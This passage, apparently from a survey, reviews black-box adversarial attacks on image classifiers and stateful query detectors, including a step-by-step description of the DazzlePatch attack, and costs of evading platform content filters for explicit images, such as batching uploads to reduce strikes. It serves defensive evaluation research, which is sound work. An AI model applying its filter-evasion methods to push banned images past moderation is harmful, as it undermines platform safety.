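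The second phase lets this detector tolerate similar but harmless pictures. In a separate test, it caught all 100 attack sequences on each image collection and flagged none of the 100 camera sequences. But real cameras can also produce drifting scores. For example, the classifier might become steadily less sure that it sees a car as evening falls over a car park. The camera sequences in this test did use successive frames, but they came from a limited set of recordings. In the main test, the researchers had shuffled the stills, which would have hidden any gradual change.

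OARS was tested only against the first phase, where it never succeeded. Nobody has yet shown how well the second phase works against an attacker who targets it. Such an attacker could reorder the queries within a gradient estimate, since the average is the same in any order, or add near-copies whose scores interrupt the drift. The detector depends on an attacker's reliance on earlier answers showing in the order of the scores, and an attacker has some control over that order.

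### False positive rates that cannot be compared

The developers of these detectors count false alarms in different ways. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 ordinary ones, and that the ordinary queries come in 140 sequences of 50. A detector flags every attack query and 64 ordinary ones. These are some of the rates its developers could report:

- **Share of ordinary queries flagged:** 64 of 7,000, or 0.9%.
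- **Share of flags that were wrong:** 64 of 1,064, or 6%.
- **Share of ordinary sequences with a flag:** 1.4% if the mistakes fall in two sequences, or 46% if they fall in 64 different ones.

The second rate also gets worse as attacks become rarer.

QPA's 0.04% is a share of ordinary queries, while the two-phase detector's 0.06 (6%) is a share of flags in a stream that contained many attacks. Lee, Fang and Chang call 0.06 the maximum, but it is the average over five attacks on ImageNet, and the figure for the Boundary attack was 0.09. Elsewhere in the paper, they use "false positive rate" to mean a share of sequences.

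Several of these tests also included Blacklight, which gives a rough idea of how hard each one was:

| Harmless inputs | What the rate counts | Blacklight | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from 100 YouTube videos | frames flagged | 31.68% | QPA: 0.23% |
| Very similar film frames of heads | frames that trigger an alarm | 25.47% | GWAD: 17.99% |
| Photographs and camera stills, mixed with attacks on ImageNet | flags that were wrong | 42% | Two-phase: 6% |
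| Camera sequences of 50 frames, ImageNet settings | sequences flagged | 96% | Two-phase: 0% |

Even rates that count the same thing can differ widely. Blacklight's developers reported a false-alarm rate of 1.74% on YouTube frames, after removing identical ones, while QPA's developers measured 31.68%. Comparing detectors within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. GWAD raised a false alarm for nearly one in five similar film frames, only a modest improvement on Blacklight, although its rate of 0.03% on ImageNet photographs looks as good as QPA's.

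## The 2026 retest, and what it means to call a defence unbroken

OARS mostly failed against AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD. Either these detectors were much stronger than Blacklight, or OARS was the wrong attack to test them with. In June 2026, at a computer-vision conference in Denver, Ali and colleagues presented a retest in which other attacks got past all three. They write that OARS had a claimed success rate of 0% against all three, but only AdvQDet's developers reported 0% for every attack.

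### Five rules for testing a detector

Ali and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests a detector should:

- measure how often it flags harmless inputs;
- use an ℓ∞ limit, under which defence is generally harder than under ℓ2;
- restart the attack several times with different random choices;
- try several perturbation limits;
- include an attack designed to get past that particular detector.

Restarts matter because an attacker can begin again with a new series of random changes whenever a detector clears its records. None of the three development teams had tested restarts. QPA's team had used an ℓ∞ limit only with NES.

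False alarms are a serious problem for AdvQDet when different classes look alike. On German traffic signs, with the stricter of its two thresholds, it wrongly matched 73% of 80 km/h signs and 32% of 30 km/h signs to signs of another kind. With the looser threshold, the rates were 99.5% and 91%. A car that photographs an 80 sign could therefore get the answer for a 30 sign. In a collection of skin photographs, Ali and colleagues found that 97% of pictures of one skin cancer matched pictures labelled non-cancerous.

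### Where the ordinary Square attack was enough

GWAD failed against the standard form of Square. Ali and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using up to 8,000 steps on each. GWAD's developers had measured the change to a picture differently. They treated the picture and the change as lists of pixel values, and allowed the change a straight-line length of at most a tenth of the original picture's. The second row of the table counts only successes that also met this limit.

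| | ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 | ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 63.8% | 99.8% |
| Success within GWAD's own limit | 63.7% | 14.9% |
| Queries flagged | 8.7% | 0.7% |

GWAD was probably too slow to catch the attack. It judges the last 256 values of Delta Similarity, and the researchers filled this record with other queries before each attack began. Square had needed only about 17 queries per picture against Stateful Detection, with the same 0.05 limit. An attack that short would end while most of GWAD's record still came from those earlier queries. When Ali and colleagues shortened the record to 16 values, GWAD flagged 36% of queries at the 0.05 limit, but the attack still succeeded on 99.5% of pictures.

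OARS with Square succeeded on only 5% of images in the developers' own test because Park and colleagues had tested GWAD with an attack adapted to a different kind of defence. The OARS version of Square recolours several squares at once, which helps against Blacklight by making successive queries less alike. GWAD instead uses the angle between changes, and Ali and colleagues found that it detects the version with several squares better than the ordinary one.

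QPA also proved vulnerable to the Square attack. On 200 ImageNet pictures, Square succeeded 1% of the time under ℓ2 limits of 0.5 and 1.0, but 32.5% of the time under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. It did so in the ℓ∞ test even though QPA flagged 98% of the queries. If these runs had the same 700-query limit as others in the retest, about 13 queries per picture got an answer, which fits QPA's need for more than 15 linked queries before it can judge them.

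The jump from 1% to 32.5% isn't only due to how the change is measured. If the ℓ2 limits are ordinary straight-line lengths, they are far stricter than the ℓ∞ limit. Altering all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 0.05 gives a change of length 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. The ℓ∞ attacker could therefore make changes at least 19 times as long as the ℓ2 limits allow.

Recolouring 150 squares at once raised the success rate against QPA to 59.5% after one run and 67.5% after five. With QPA's daily resets, five runs would take about five days instead of the 333 days its developers had estimated.

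### DazzlePatch

AdvQDet withstood Square much better. The ordinary version of Square succeeded on 4.5% of pictures, always on the first query. Ali and colleagues count these as failures of the classifier, since no detector can recognise an attack from a single query. They designed a new attack, DazzlePatch, to get past AdvQDet.

DazzlePatch relies on a gap between what the perturbation limit covers and what a detector sees. The limit applies only to the final adversarial example, and the attacker can alter the queries along the way as much as they like. Suppose the target is a picture of a panda, 224 pixels square. The attack proceeds as follows:

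1. The attacker cuts out the central 160 by 160 pixels, about half the picture's area.
2. The attacker makes a small change to this patch with Square and pastes it into the middle of an unrelated photograph, such as one of a snowmobile.
3. The service classifies the combined picture. If it doesn't flag the query, the attacker uses the scores to decide whether to keep the change.
4. The attacker tries another change, with a different photograph around the patch.
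5. Once the classifier gets the combined picture wrong, the attacker keeps going to make it more confident in the wrong answer.
6. At the end, the attacker puts the panda picture's own border back.

The finished picture differs from the original only in the centre, and by no more than the limit allows. As with query blinding, a change that works on the disguised picture may not work on the real one, because the changed patch has to fool the classifier without the snowmobile around it. Step 5 is meant to make the change more likely to work on the real picture. Without it, success against AdvQDet in one run fell from 21% to 13.5%. Against AdvQDet, the attack also tests each change with three different borders and combines the results, so it can try about 233 changes within the 700-query limit.

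The borders have to show something recognisable. When the researchers filled them with random noise, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of queries and the attack succeeded on only 5% of pictures. Noise and checkerboards have little effect on the encoder, so it still recognised the panda. Tiny CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to fill the border didn't work well either. In a 900-step test, AdvQDet flagged 97% of queries with those borders, compared with 45% when the borders came from Open Images, a large public collection of photographs. The main tests used 993 photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs, chosen to make the task difficult because their backgrounds look alike.

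The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures on which each attack succeeded by the end of a given run. The Square attack in this comparison recolours 170 squares at a time.

| Runs so far | Latest ℓ∞ limit | Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping as an extra defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
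| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

AdvQDet's developers had tested it with a limit of 0.05, where DazzlePatch reached 39%. By then, repeated runs were adding few new successes. According to run-by-run figures from Ali and colleagues, the first run fooled the classifier on 42 pictures, the next four on 27 more, and runs six to ten on only nine more. Most of the later gains came from raising the limit.

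The 75.5% figure also overstates how badly DazzlePatch beat the detector. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the Square queries, so Square got about two answers per run. An attacker can hardly learn anything from two answers, so Square's successes must have come almost entirely from strong random patterns that fooled the classifier straight away. By the last run, such patterns had fooled the classifier on 49% of pictures. DazzlePatch's disguise therefore added 26.5 percentage points at the loosest limit and 14.5 at the original one.

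The results for repeated runs depend on AdvQDet clearing its records between runs. If it kept the records, queries from a new run could match those from earlier ones. The single-run figure of 21% is a better guide for a service that keeps its records for a very long time.

A service that returns only labels would also be harder to attack. DazzlePatch learns only from queries that the detector hasn't flagged, and AdvQDet hides a collision by repeating an earlier answer. If that answer is a long list of scores, an exact repeat would probably reveal the collision, but a repeated label would not. Ali and colleagues used scores throughout and left a label-only version for future work.

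Against QPA, DazzlePatch succeeded on 34.5% of pictures in one run and 54.5% after five runs, somewhat less than Square with 150 squares. But QPA flagged only about 3% of DazzlePatch's queries, compared with 17% to 20% of Square's.

### Random cropping as a repair

Ali and colleagues also tested a repair, random resized cropping. The system cuts a random part out of each query and enlarges it to full size. This often removes much of the snowmobile border and leaves mostly panda, so AdvQDet is more likely to recognise the patch. In the first run, the share of queries flagged rose from 41% to 56%, and attack success fell from 21% to 11%.

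According to the paper's summary, cropping reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. That figure is in percentage points, as success fell from 75.5% to 49% after 22 runs at the loosest limit. At the original limit, the reduction after ten runs was 17.5 points. Against AdvQDet with cropping, DazzlePatch did about as well as Square had done without cropping, so cropping removed most of the advantage of disguising the queries.

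A more determined attacker could recover some of the lost success. The researchers shrank the patch to 130 by 130 pixels, about a third of the picture, tested each change with 20 borders, and allowed 5,000 queries instead of 700. Success in a single run rose from 11% to 17%, and AdvQDet flagged only 17% of queries. They did not report how cropping affects false alarms or the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the repair's drawbacks are not fully known.

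### When a failed attack makes a defence look strong

A test with a 0% success rate may have used a bad attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined white-box evaluations of seven published defences, most already known to be faulty, to see whether simple checks would have exposed the faults. One team had run its attack for only 10 steps and reported that the classifier still labelled 48% of pictures correctly. With 100 steps, that fell to 0%. In another test, numerical problems had left the attack without a usable gradient, and fixing them cut accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%.

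Pintor and colleagues describe six ways an attack can fail and a check for each. They did not study stateful detectors, but most of the failures have close counterparts there, given in the last column.

| Failure | Check | Counterpart in a test of a detector |
|---|---|---|
| The attack has no usable gradient | See whether the gradient is zero or produces an error | The detector rejects nearly every query, so the attack learns nothing |
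| Randomness makes the gradient misleading | See whether tiny changes to the input have erratic effects | False answers or random cropping mislead the attack |
| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Compare the final image with all earlier ones | The same error can occur |
| The attack stops too soon | See whether it was still improving in its last steps | The attack runs out of queries |
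| The attack ignores part of the defence | See whether it beats a copy without that part but not the real system | The attack has no way to respond to rejections |
| The attack gets stuck | Remove the perturbation limit and see whether it still fails | The attack fails even when there is no detector |

The third failure affected standard attack code in the four most widely used Python libraries for creating adversarial examples. Detailed guidelines alone hadn't prevented such errors, as other researchers found faulty evaluations of 13 defences published after the guidelines appeared. Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a defence is strong, since a better attack may still exist.

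Running each attack without the detector is a simple way to find bad settings, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found with BAGS. *Query Provenance Analysis* also reports this baseline. Without a defence, NES succeeded only 40% of the time on handwritten digits, and QEBA succeeded on only 53% of ImageNet pictures. A low success rate against QPA is therefore weaker evidence for the defence in those two cases than in the many where the attack always succeeded without it.

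The 0% for OARS against AdvQDet should also have raised suspicion. Ali and colleagues repeated that test with OARS and Square, and it still scored 0% after five runs. AdvQDet flagged all but about three of the 700 queries in each run, and OARS used those three to work out how many squares to recolour. Ordinary Square fooled the classifier on 4.5% of pictures with its first query, so OARS did worse than an attacker who learned nothing from the detector. Against QPA, OARS succeeded on 4% of pictures in one run, compared with 32.5% for ordinary Square.

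### How Blacklight scored 0%

Feng and colleagues ended each attack on Blacklight at its first collision, a method they attribute to earlier researchers, and got 0% for all six standard attacks. Li and colleagues also got 0%, but they report letting their attacks continue after rejections, so stopping early explains only the first result.

Feng and colleagues also ran the attacks with one change: after a rejection, the attacker drew a replacement query at random. The size of the nudges and steps stayed the same. These are the success rates against Blacklight:

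| Attack | Images | Stop at first rejection | Replace rejected queries | Full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 79% | 81% |
| SurFree | ImageNet | 0% | 71% | 93% |
| SurFree | Celebrity faces | 0% | 93% | 98% |
| Boundary | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 7% | 98% |
| Boundary | ImageNet | 0% | 28% | 38% |
| Boundary | Celebrity faces | 0% | 51% | 73% |
| NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA | All three | 0% | 0% | 50% to 100% |

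The stopping rule had hidden nearly all of SurFree's strength. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who tried again after a rejection needed an average of 48 queries. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA still failed because their queries were too close together, and replacing a rejected query with another just as close didn't help. Li and colleagues' attacks had the same weakness, so continuing after rejections didn't help them either.

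Some of the other tests by Li and colleagues had much the same effect as stopping at the first collision. They disguised queries by adding noise or by shifting, rotating or enlarging the picture, then reported what share of the successful attacks Blacklight detected. NES with shifted queries succeeded on all 20 pictures, and Blacklight detected all 20 attacks. But an attack counted as detected if Blacklight flagged even one query, and an attacker loses only that query to a single flag. The result doesn't show whether the attack would have succeeded if Blacklight had rejected the flagged queries.

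They also tried to anticipate more efficient attacks by deleting most of the queries from recordings of existing attacks. With only ten queries left, Blacklight detected 91% of HopSkipJump attacks but only 31% of label-only NES attacks. However, real attackers can design their queries to avoid the detector, which a test on recordings can't capture. In 2026, Liu and colleagues made a randomised version of their fast label-only attack that varied its queries enough to keep their fingerprints from matching. They counted any detection as a failure for the attack, and Blacklight detected none of the attacks on ImageNet.

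Ending the test at the first collision is fair if the system bans the account and the attacker can't easily replace it. If the system only rejects queries, the test has to let the attacker try again.

### Where each detector stands

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Broken" means that outside researchers have published an attack that usually works under realistic conditions.

| Detector | Status | Main evidence |
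|---|---|---|
| Stateful Detection | Broken | Ordinary attacks succeed on 98% to 100% of pictures, with 2 to 21 accounts |
| Blacklight | Broken | OARS succeeds on 81% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures |
| PIHA | Broken | OARS succeeds on 67% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures |
| IIoT-SDA | Broken | Ordinary SurFree succeeds on 91% of malware samples, and three OARS attacks on all of them |
| QPA | Broken if the service returns scores | Square with 150 squares succeeds on 59.5% of pictures in one run |
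| GWAD | Broken if the service returns scores | Ordinary Square succeeds on 63.7% of pictures within GWAD's own limit |
| AdvQDet | Weakened | DazzlePatch succeeds on 21% of pictures in one run and 39% after ten, at the original limit |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | Partly repaired, but tested only by the team that proposed it | DazzlePatch succeeds on 11% of pictures in one run, or 17% with more queries |
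| Two-phase detector of 2026 | Apparently attacked only by its developers | OARS scored 0% against the first phase, on 20 pictures from each of two collections |

The retest used GWAD without the Screener, its filter for unrelated pictures. Nobody outside the original team appears to have tested GWAD with the Screener. However, the Square attack succeeded without mixing in any unrelated pictures, so there is little reason to expect the filter to stop it.

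The two-phase detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* remains unbroken, but the evidence for its robustness is weak. The OARS attacks in its test failed even against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so they may have been poorly run. Even if they were well run, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

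Lee, Fang and Chang argue that evading their detector would require changing the picture too much for the attack to be useful. DazzlePatch undermines this argument, because its queries can differ enormously from the original while the finished picture stays within the limit. But they did foresee an attacker who keeps the important part of a picture and changes the background, which is partly why their detector compares small windows instead of whole pictures. On ImageNet, it needs only about eight of 75 windows to match. DazzlePatch leaves half the panda picture in place, so it may well set off the first phase, which would be a good thing to test next.

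Outside researchers have broken or weakened all seven of the other detectors in the table, counting AdvQDet once. This record may be somewhat misleading, since researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. But the papers introducing nearly all seven had reported very low attack success rates, so a new detector's good results in its own paper are weak evidence of how it will do against outsiders.

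A detector can still be useful after an attack on it is published. At its original limit, AdvQDet stopped about four in five DazzlePatch attacks in a single run, even though the attacker had scores and suitable photographs. Without a defence, Square normally succeeds on nearly every picture. A service that receives varied photographs and returns only labels could still benefit from AdvQDet, though the retest didn't measure how often a label-only attack would get past it. For a service that reads traffic signs, AdvQDet's false alarms would be a bigger problem than DazzlePatch.

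## What flagged queries cost the attacker

An attacker trying to get past a content filter starts with a picture that the platform bans, such as an explicit one, and tries to alter it slightly so that the filter lets it through. Each time an attempt fails, the filter has recognised a banned picture, so the platform has evidence against the account without comparing any queries. A failed query to a photo-labelling service, by contrast, looks innocent by itself.

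Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers were wrong to rank attacks by their total number of queries. That measure makes sense if a service charges the same for every query. On a social network, however, uploading a harmless picture has almost no consequences for the attacker, while a blocked picture can lead to throttling, suspension or the loss of the account. The paper therefore counts flagged queries separately, meaning those that the filter labels as bad. These include a photograph of a puppy that the filter wrongly blocks, but not an explicit picture that gets through.

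### Why half the queries or more are flagged

Debenedetti and colleagues first measured existing hard-label attacks on an ImageNet classifier. They treated the picture's own class as the forbidden one, so in an attack on a picture of a panda, every "panda" answer counted as a flag. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the typical change in the picture to a fixed size (a length of 10 for ℓ2, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps for ℓ∞).

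| Attack | Limit | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

OPT measures how far away the boundary is in many random directions. RayS reverses the change in one rectangle of the image at a time, and keeps the reversal if it brings the boundary closer.

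In these attacks, the attacker learns most from queries whose answers they can't predict, and those lie near the boundary. In a binary search, the boundary is equally likely to be in either half of the interval, so the filter flags about half of the midpoints. It also flags about half of the queries HopSkipJump uses to estimate a gradient, because the boundary is nearly flat up close and about half of the small random steps from a point on it land on the flagged side.

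Score-based attacks would do even worse. They usually start from the original picture and move gradually towards the boundary, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. But a platform has little reason to show users the filter scores these attacks need.

### Buying fewer flags with more queries

The stealthier attacks borrow from a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which a dropped egg survives, while breaking as few eggs as possible. With only one egg, the safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Likewise, the attacker starts from a picture that the filter accepts and moves towards the explicit original in tiny steps until the first flag, which marks the boundary.

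If the line between the two pictures has 10,000 steps, the attacker has these choices:

| Search | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about 7 | about 14 |
| Strides of 100 steps, then single steps | at most 2 | at most about 200 |
| Single steps throughout | 1 | up to 10,000 |

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate gradients, with each query testing whether one nudge crosses the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these tests with OPT's distance measurements, each made by a slow search that moves one step at a time. One flagged query then yields a distance instead of a yes or no, so the attacker can use a twentieth as many directions. RayS can reduce the number of flagged queries further. It only has to check that a new direction is better than the old one, so the attacker can stop searching once the distance has shrunk by 10%, often before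 the filter has flagged anything.

The stealthy versions drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags than the originals. The largest reduction was for OPT, from 4,975 to 686, but it took about 350 times as many unflagged queries. Stealthy HopSkipJump drew the fewest flags of any ℓ2 attack, although its reduction was only 1.5 to 1.8 times. On three classifiers, stealthy RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as ordinary RayS, and only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. A version that first searched in strides needed 1.77 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than ordinary RayS on ImageNet.

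### Putting a price on both kinds of query

Whether a stealthy attack is worthwhile depends on how much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, define

total cost = c × flagged queries + unflagged queries,

where c is the number of unflagged queries that cost as much as one flagged query. Ordinary attacks suit a c of 1. The stealthy attacks of 2023 treat c as infinite, because they ignore the cost of unflagged queries.

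Ordinary HopSkipJump used 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries on ImageNet. The stealthy version used about 611 flagged queries, a 1.56-fold reduction, but needed about 1.13 million unflagged queries, about 1,419 times as many.

| c | Ordinary HopSkipJump | Stealthy HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 953 + 799 = 1,752 | 611 + 1.13 million ≈ 1.13 million |
| 100 | 95,300 + 799 = 96,099 | 61,100 + 1.13 million ≈ 1.19 million |
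| 10,000 | 9.53 million + 799 ≈ 9.53 million | 6.11 million + 1.13 million ≈ 7.24 million |

Stealthy HopSkipJump becomes cheaper only when c exceeds about 3,300. Stealthy RayS makes about 141 fewer flagged queries but about 200 more unflagged ones, so it becomes cheaper once c exceeds about 1.4.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate c at 1,000 to 10,000 on Facebook and Twitter, based on the platforms' published rules. An example from Salmani and colleagues suggests a lower figure. They assume that X (formerly Twitter), which then allowed 2,400 posts a day, suspends an account after 10 violations. If the filter flags half of an attacker's posts, the account is suspended after about 20 posts. At 10 flags per account, the 953 flags of ordinary HopSkipJump would use up 96 accounts.

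Stealthy HopSkipJump sends roughly a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches its daily limit, the million unflagged queries take about 400 more. One account provides either 10 flagged queries or 2,400 unflagged ones, so c is 240, which is far too low for this attack to be worthwhile.

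An attacker could wait until the next day instead of opening a new account. Ten accounts could then send the million posts in about six weeks. In 2026, X cut the limit for free accounts from 2,400 posts a day to 50, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Free accounts on X are now limited to 50 posts a day* (2026). At that rate, ten accounts would need more than five years. X also allows unverified accounts 200 replies a day, and if the attacker could use those too, the million queries would still take over a year.

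The lower limit hardly affects stealthy RayS. Its 103 flagged and roughly 290 unflagged queries on ImageNet would need 11 accounts if each is allowed 10 violations, and those accounts could send all the queries in a day. A tight posting limit stops attackers from replacing flagged queries with huge numbers of unflagged ones, but it does little against an attack that needs few queries of either kind.

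### Attacks that take the price into account

Salmani and colleagues adapt both the search and the gradient estimate to the value of c. Their search divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, starting from the unflagged end. If c is 99, the first query lies a hundredth of the way along. If the filter accepts it, the next query lies a hundredth of the remaining distance further on. If the filter flags it, the boundary lies within the stretch just covered. When c is 1, this is a binary search, and when c is very large, it becomes the single-step search of 2023. In a test with c at 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

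Debenedetti and colleagues thought HopSkipJump's own gradient estimate would be hard to make stealthier, because avoiding flags seemed to require knowing the boundary's shape in advance. Salmani and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the centre of the nudges slightly into the unflagged region. Fewer nudges then cross the boundary, but each one that does is more informative, so the attacker gives it more weight. If the filter accepts 90% of the nudges, each flagged one gets a weight of 0.9 and each unflagged one 0.1.

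As a rough calculation, suppose the boundary is flat and an ordinary estimate uses 100 nudges, of which the filter flags 50. If the attacker moves the centre so that the filter flags only 10%, an equally accurate estimate needs about 186 nudges, of which the filter flags about 19. The attacker makes 31 fewer flagged queries but 117 more unflagged ones, which is worthwhile once c exceeds about 4. Moving the centre further would avoid more flags but take many more queries, so the best distance depends on c.

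The tests used 500 ImageNet pictures. With c at 1,000 and a total budget of 250,000, the attacker can make fewer than 250 flagged queries. With this budget, the median change on one classifier had length 22.5 for ordinary HopSkipJump and 10.7 for the adapted version. When c was 10,000 or more, the adapted versions of four attacks, including HopSkipJump and SurFree, beat stealthy HopSkipJump, even when only flagged queries counted. The summary of the conference version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), reports changes up to 40% smaller. These costs are calculated, since no accounts were suspended during the tests. The method also assumes a nearly flat boundary and adds a setting that the attacker may have to tune.

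### Would a few hundred flags give the attacker away?

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 pictures. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, at up to 32 brightness steps per pixel value, but left the content recognisable. If a platform allowed seven flags per account, the ordinary attack would use up 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12. At the US price for passing a text-message check, 12 accounts would cost about $3.

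In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that this overlooks what a defender would do. They write that even a few hundred bad queries "are plenty to alert defenders to suspicious activity". They compare this to a login page, which locks an account after several wrong passwords, whereas researchers usually let an attacker keep guessing. Even an alarm that doesn't stop the attack by itself gives the defender time to tighten limits, make detectors more sensitive or block the attacker.

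Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) also argue, in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, that published results overstate how efficient attacks are against real cloud services, which they attribute to common mistakes. But if an attack on a content filter could take as few queries as Liu and colleagues' attack on commercial labelling services, it would typically draw a couple of dozen flags at most, even if every query failed.

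A few hundred flags are easy to see in one account's history. They protect the platform only if it counts them, connects them to the same attacker and acts on them. Eykholt and colleagues describe three real systems that attackers or researchers could query freely. In one case, researchers sent many emails through the security company Proofpoint, whose filter attached its scores to the messages. They used the scores to train a surrogate model and find ways past the filter. In another, fraudsters submitted fake faces to a Chinese identity check in 2018, with no penalty for failed attempts.

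Even a platform that counts violations may not count every flag. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company may count several posts it removes at once as a single strike, and strikes expire after a year. This could help an attacker who sends queries in batches. The nudges for one gradient estimate don't depend on each other's answers, so the attacker could upload 100 together. If the filter flagged 50 and Meta counted them as one strike, the number of strikes would depend on the number of batches. A step-by-step search doesn't have this advantage, because the attacker has to stop at the first flag.

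Connecting flags to one attacker is harder when the attacker has many accounts. Meta's *Disabling accounts* lists accounts created to evade restrictions among those Meta removes, but Meta first has to recognise them. An attacker may also be able to avoid the platform until the picture is ready. The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked charged the same for every query and had no penalty for submitting explicit pictures, since customers buy it to check such pictures. If a platform used the same detector, an attacker could develop the adversarial example through the vendor's service and upload only the finished picture.

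Platforms also have good reason to tolerate some flags. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless photograph in 1,000, and an honest user uploads 1,000 holiday pictures. If the platform banned accounts at the first flag, this user would have a 63% chance of losing theirs. Banning at the seventh flag would reduce that to about one in 12,000 if the errors were independent. In practice they wouldn't be, because a filter that mistakes one beach photograph for an explicit one may make the same mistake with the next.

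Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) says Meta raised its thresholds to make penalties more proportionate. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike usually brings only a warning. The seventh blocks posting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and each one from the tenth for 30 days. Collecting 79 strikes on one account would mean nearly six years of waiting, and Meta would probably disable the account long before that. It may also remove an account after more than five strikes. For the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation, Meta can remove an account after one violation. If it did so each time, an attack that drew 79 flags would use up 79 accounts instead of 12.

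Avoiding the filter's flags can make an attack more visible to a stateful detector. A search that moves in single steps sends many near-identical queries in a row, and spreading them out, as OARS does, makes the search less precise. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include such detectors in their measure of stealth, and Salmani and colleagues did not test against them. A platform that both counted flags and looked for near-identical queries would make it harder for an attacker to reduce one by increasing the other.

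## One defence that depends on failed attacks being noticed

If a failed attempt gets the attacker caught, the defender has far fewer attacks to worry about. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef around this idea. It trains a classifier only against transfer attacks from public models and leaves query-based attacks to system-level defences. They assume an attacker who can download any public model for the same task and build adversarial examples on it, but can't train a network or send the target a long series of queries.

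They justify the last restriction by assuming that either a failed attack gets the attacker caught at once, as in authentication and malware detection, or another defence stops repeated queries.

### Training against other people's models

Ordinary adversarial training works out the most damaging change for the model as it currently stands, trains on the altered picture, and repeats this as the model changes. PubDef computes its altered pictures in advance, on public models. Training then tries to reduce

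L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y),  summed over the attacks i

where f is the classifier, x is a picture of class y, xᵢ is the version of it made by attack i, L measures how wrong an answer is, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. Each attack is a pair, made up of one public model and one algorithm for computing the change. Choosing a pair at random at each step worked well in most tests. On ImageNet, it worked better to give more weight to the attacks that currently did the most damage.

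Sitawarin and colleagues arrived at this by modelling attack and defence as a game. In a small version with four attacks, the defender trained four classifiers, one against each attack, and picked one at random to answer. When both sides played optimally, the defender classified 73% of pictures correctly. A single classifier trained against all four attacks classified 90% to 96% correctly, depending on the attack.

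The choice of public models matters more than their number. The researchers grouped the models by training method: ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training (for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits), and training to cope with corrupted pictures. They used one model from each group, but only three in total on ImageNet, where public ℓ2 models are scarce. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption group cut accuracy under the best attack from 88.6% to 56.9%. Training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about the same amount.

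### The 264 attacks

The tests combined 24 public models with 11 algorithms, making 264 transfer attacks. PubDef was trained against three or four of these, all using the same basic algorithm. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and under whichever of the 264 attacks lowered it most.

| Classifier | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, best attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, best attack |
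|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

PubDef did much better than adversarial training on both measures. It also held up fairly well against attacks it had not trained against. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks used in training and 7.6 points lower under the unfamiliar ones. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks resemble each other more than researchers had assumed. On CIFAR-10, attacks that combined four public models did slightly less damage than the best attack from a single model, although the team left more sophisticated combinations to future work.

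The 63% accuracy was measured on the assumption that the attacker can't try again. The attacker picks one of the 264 attacks and sends one version of each picture. An attacker who could send all 264 versions would need only one to work, so accuracy could be lower.

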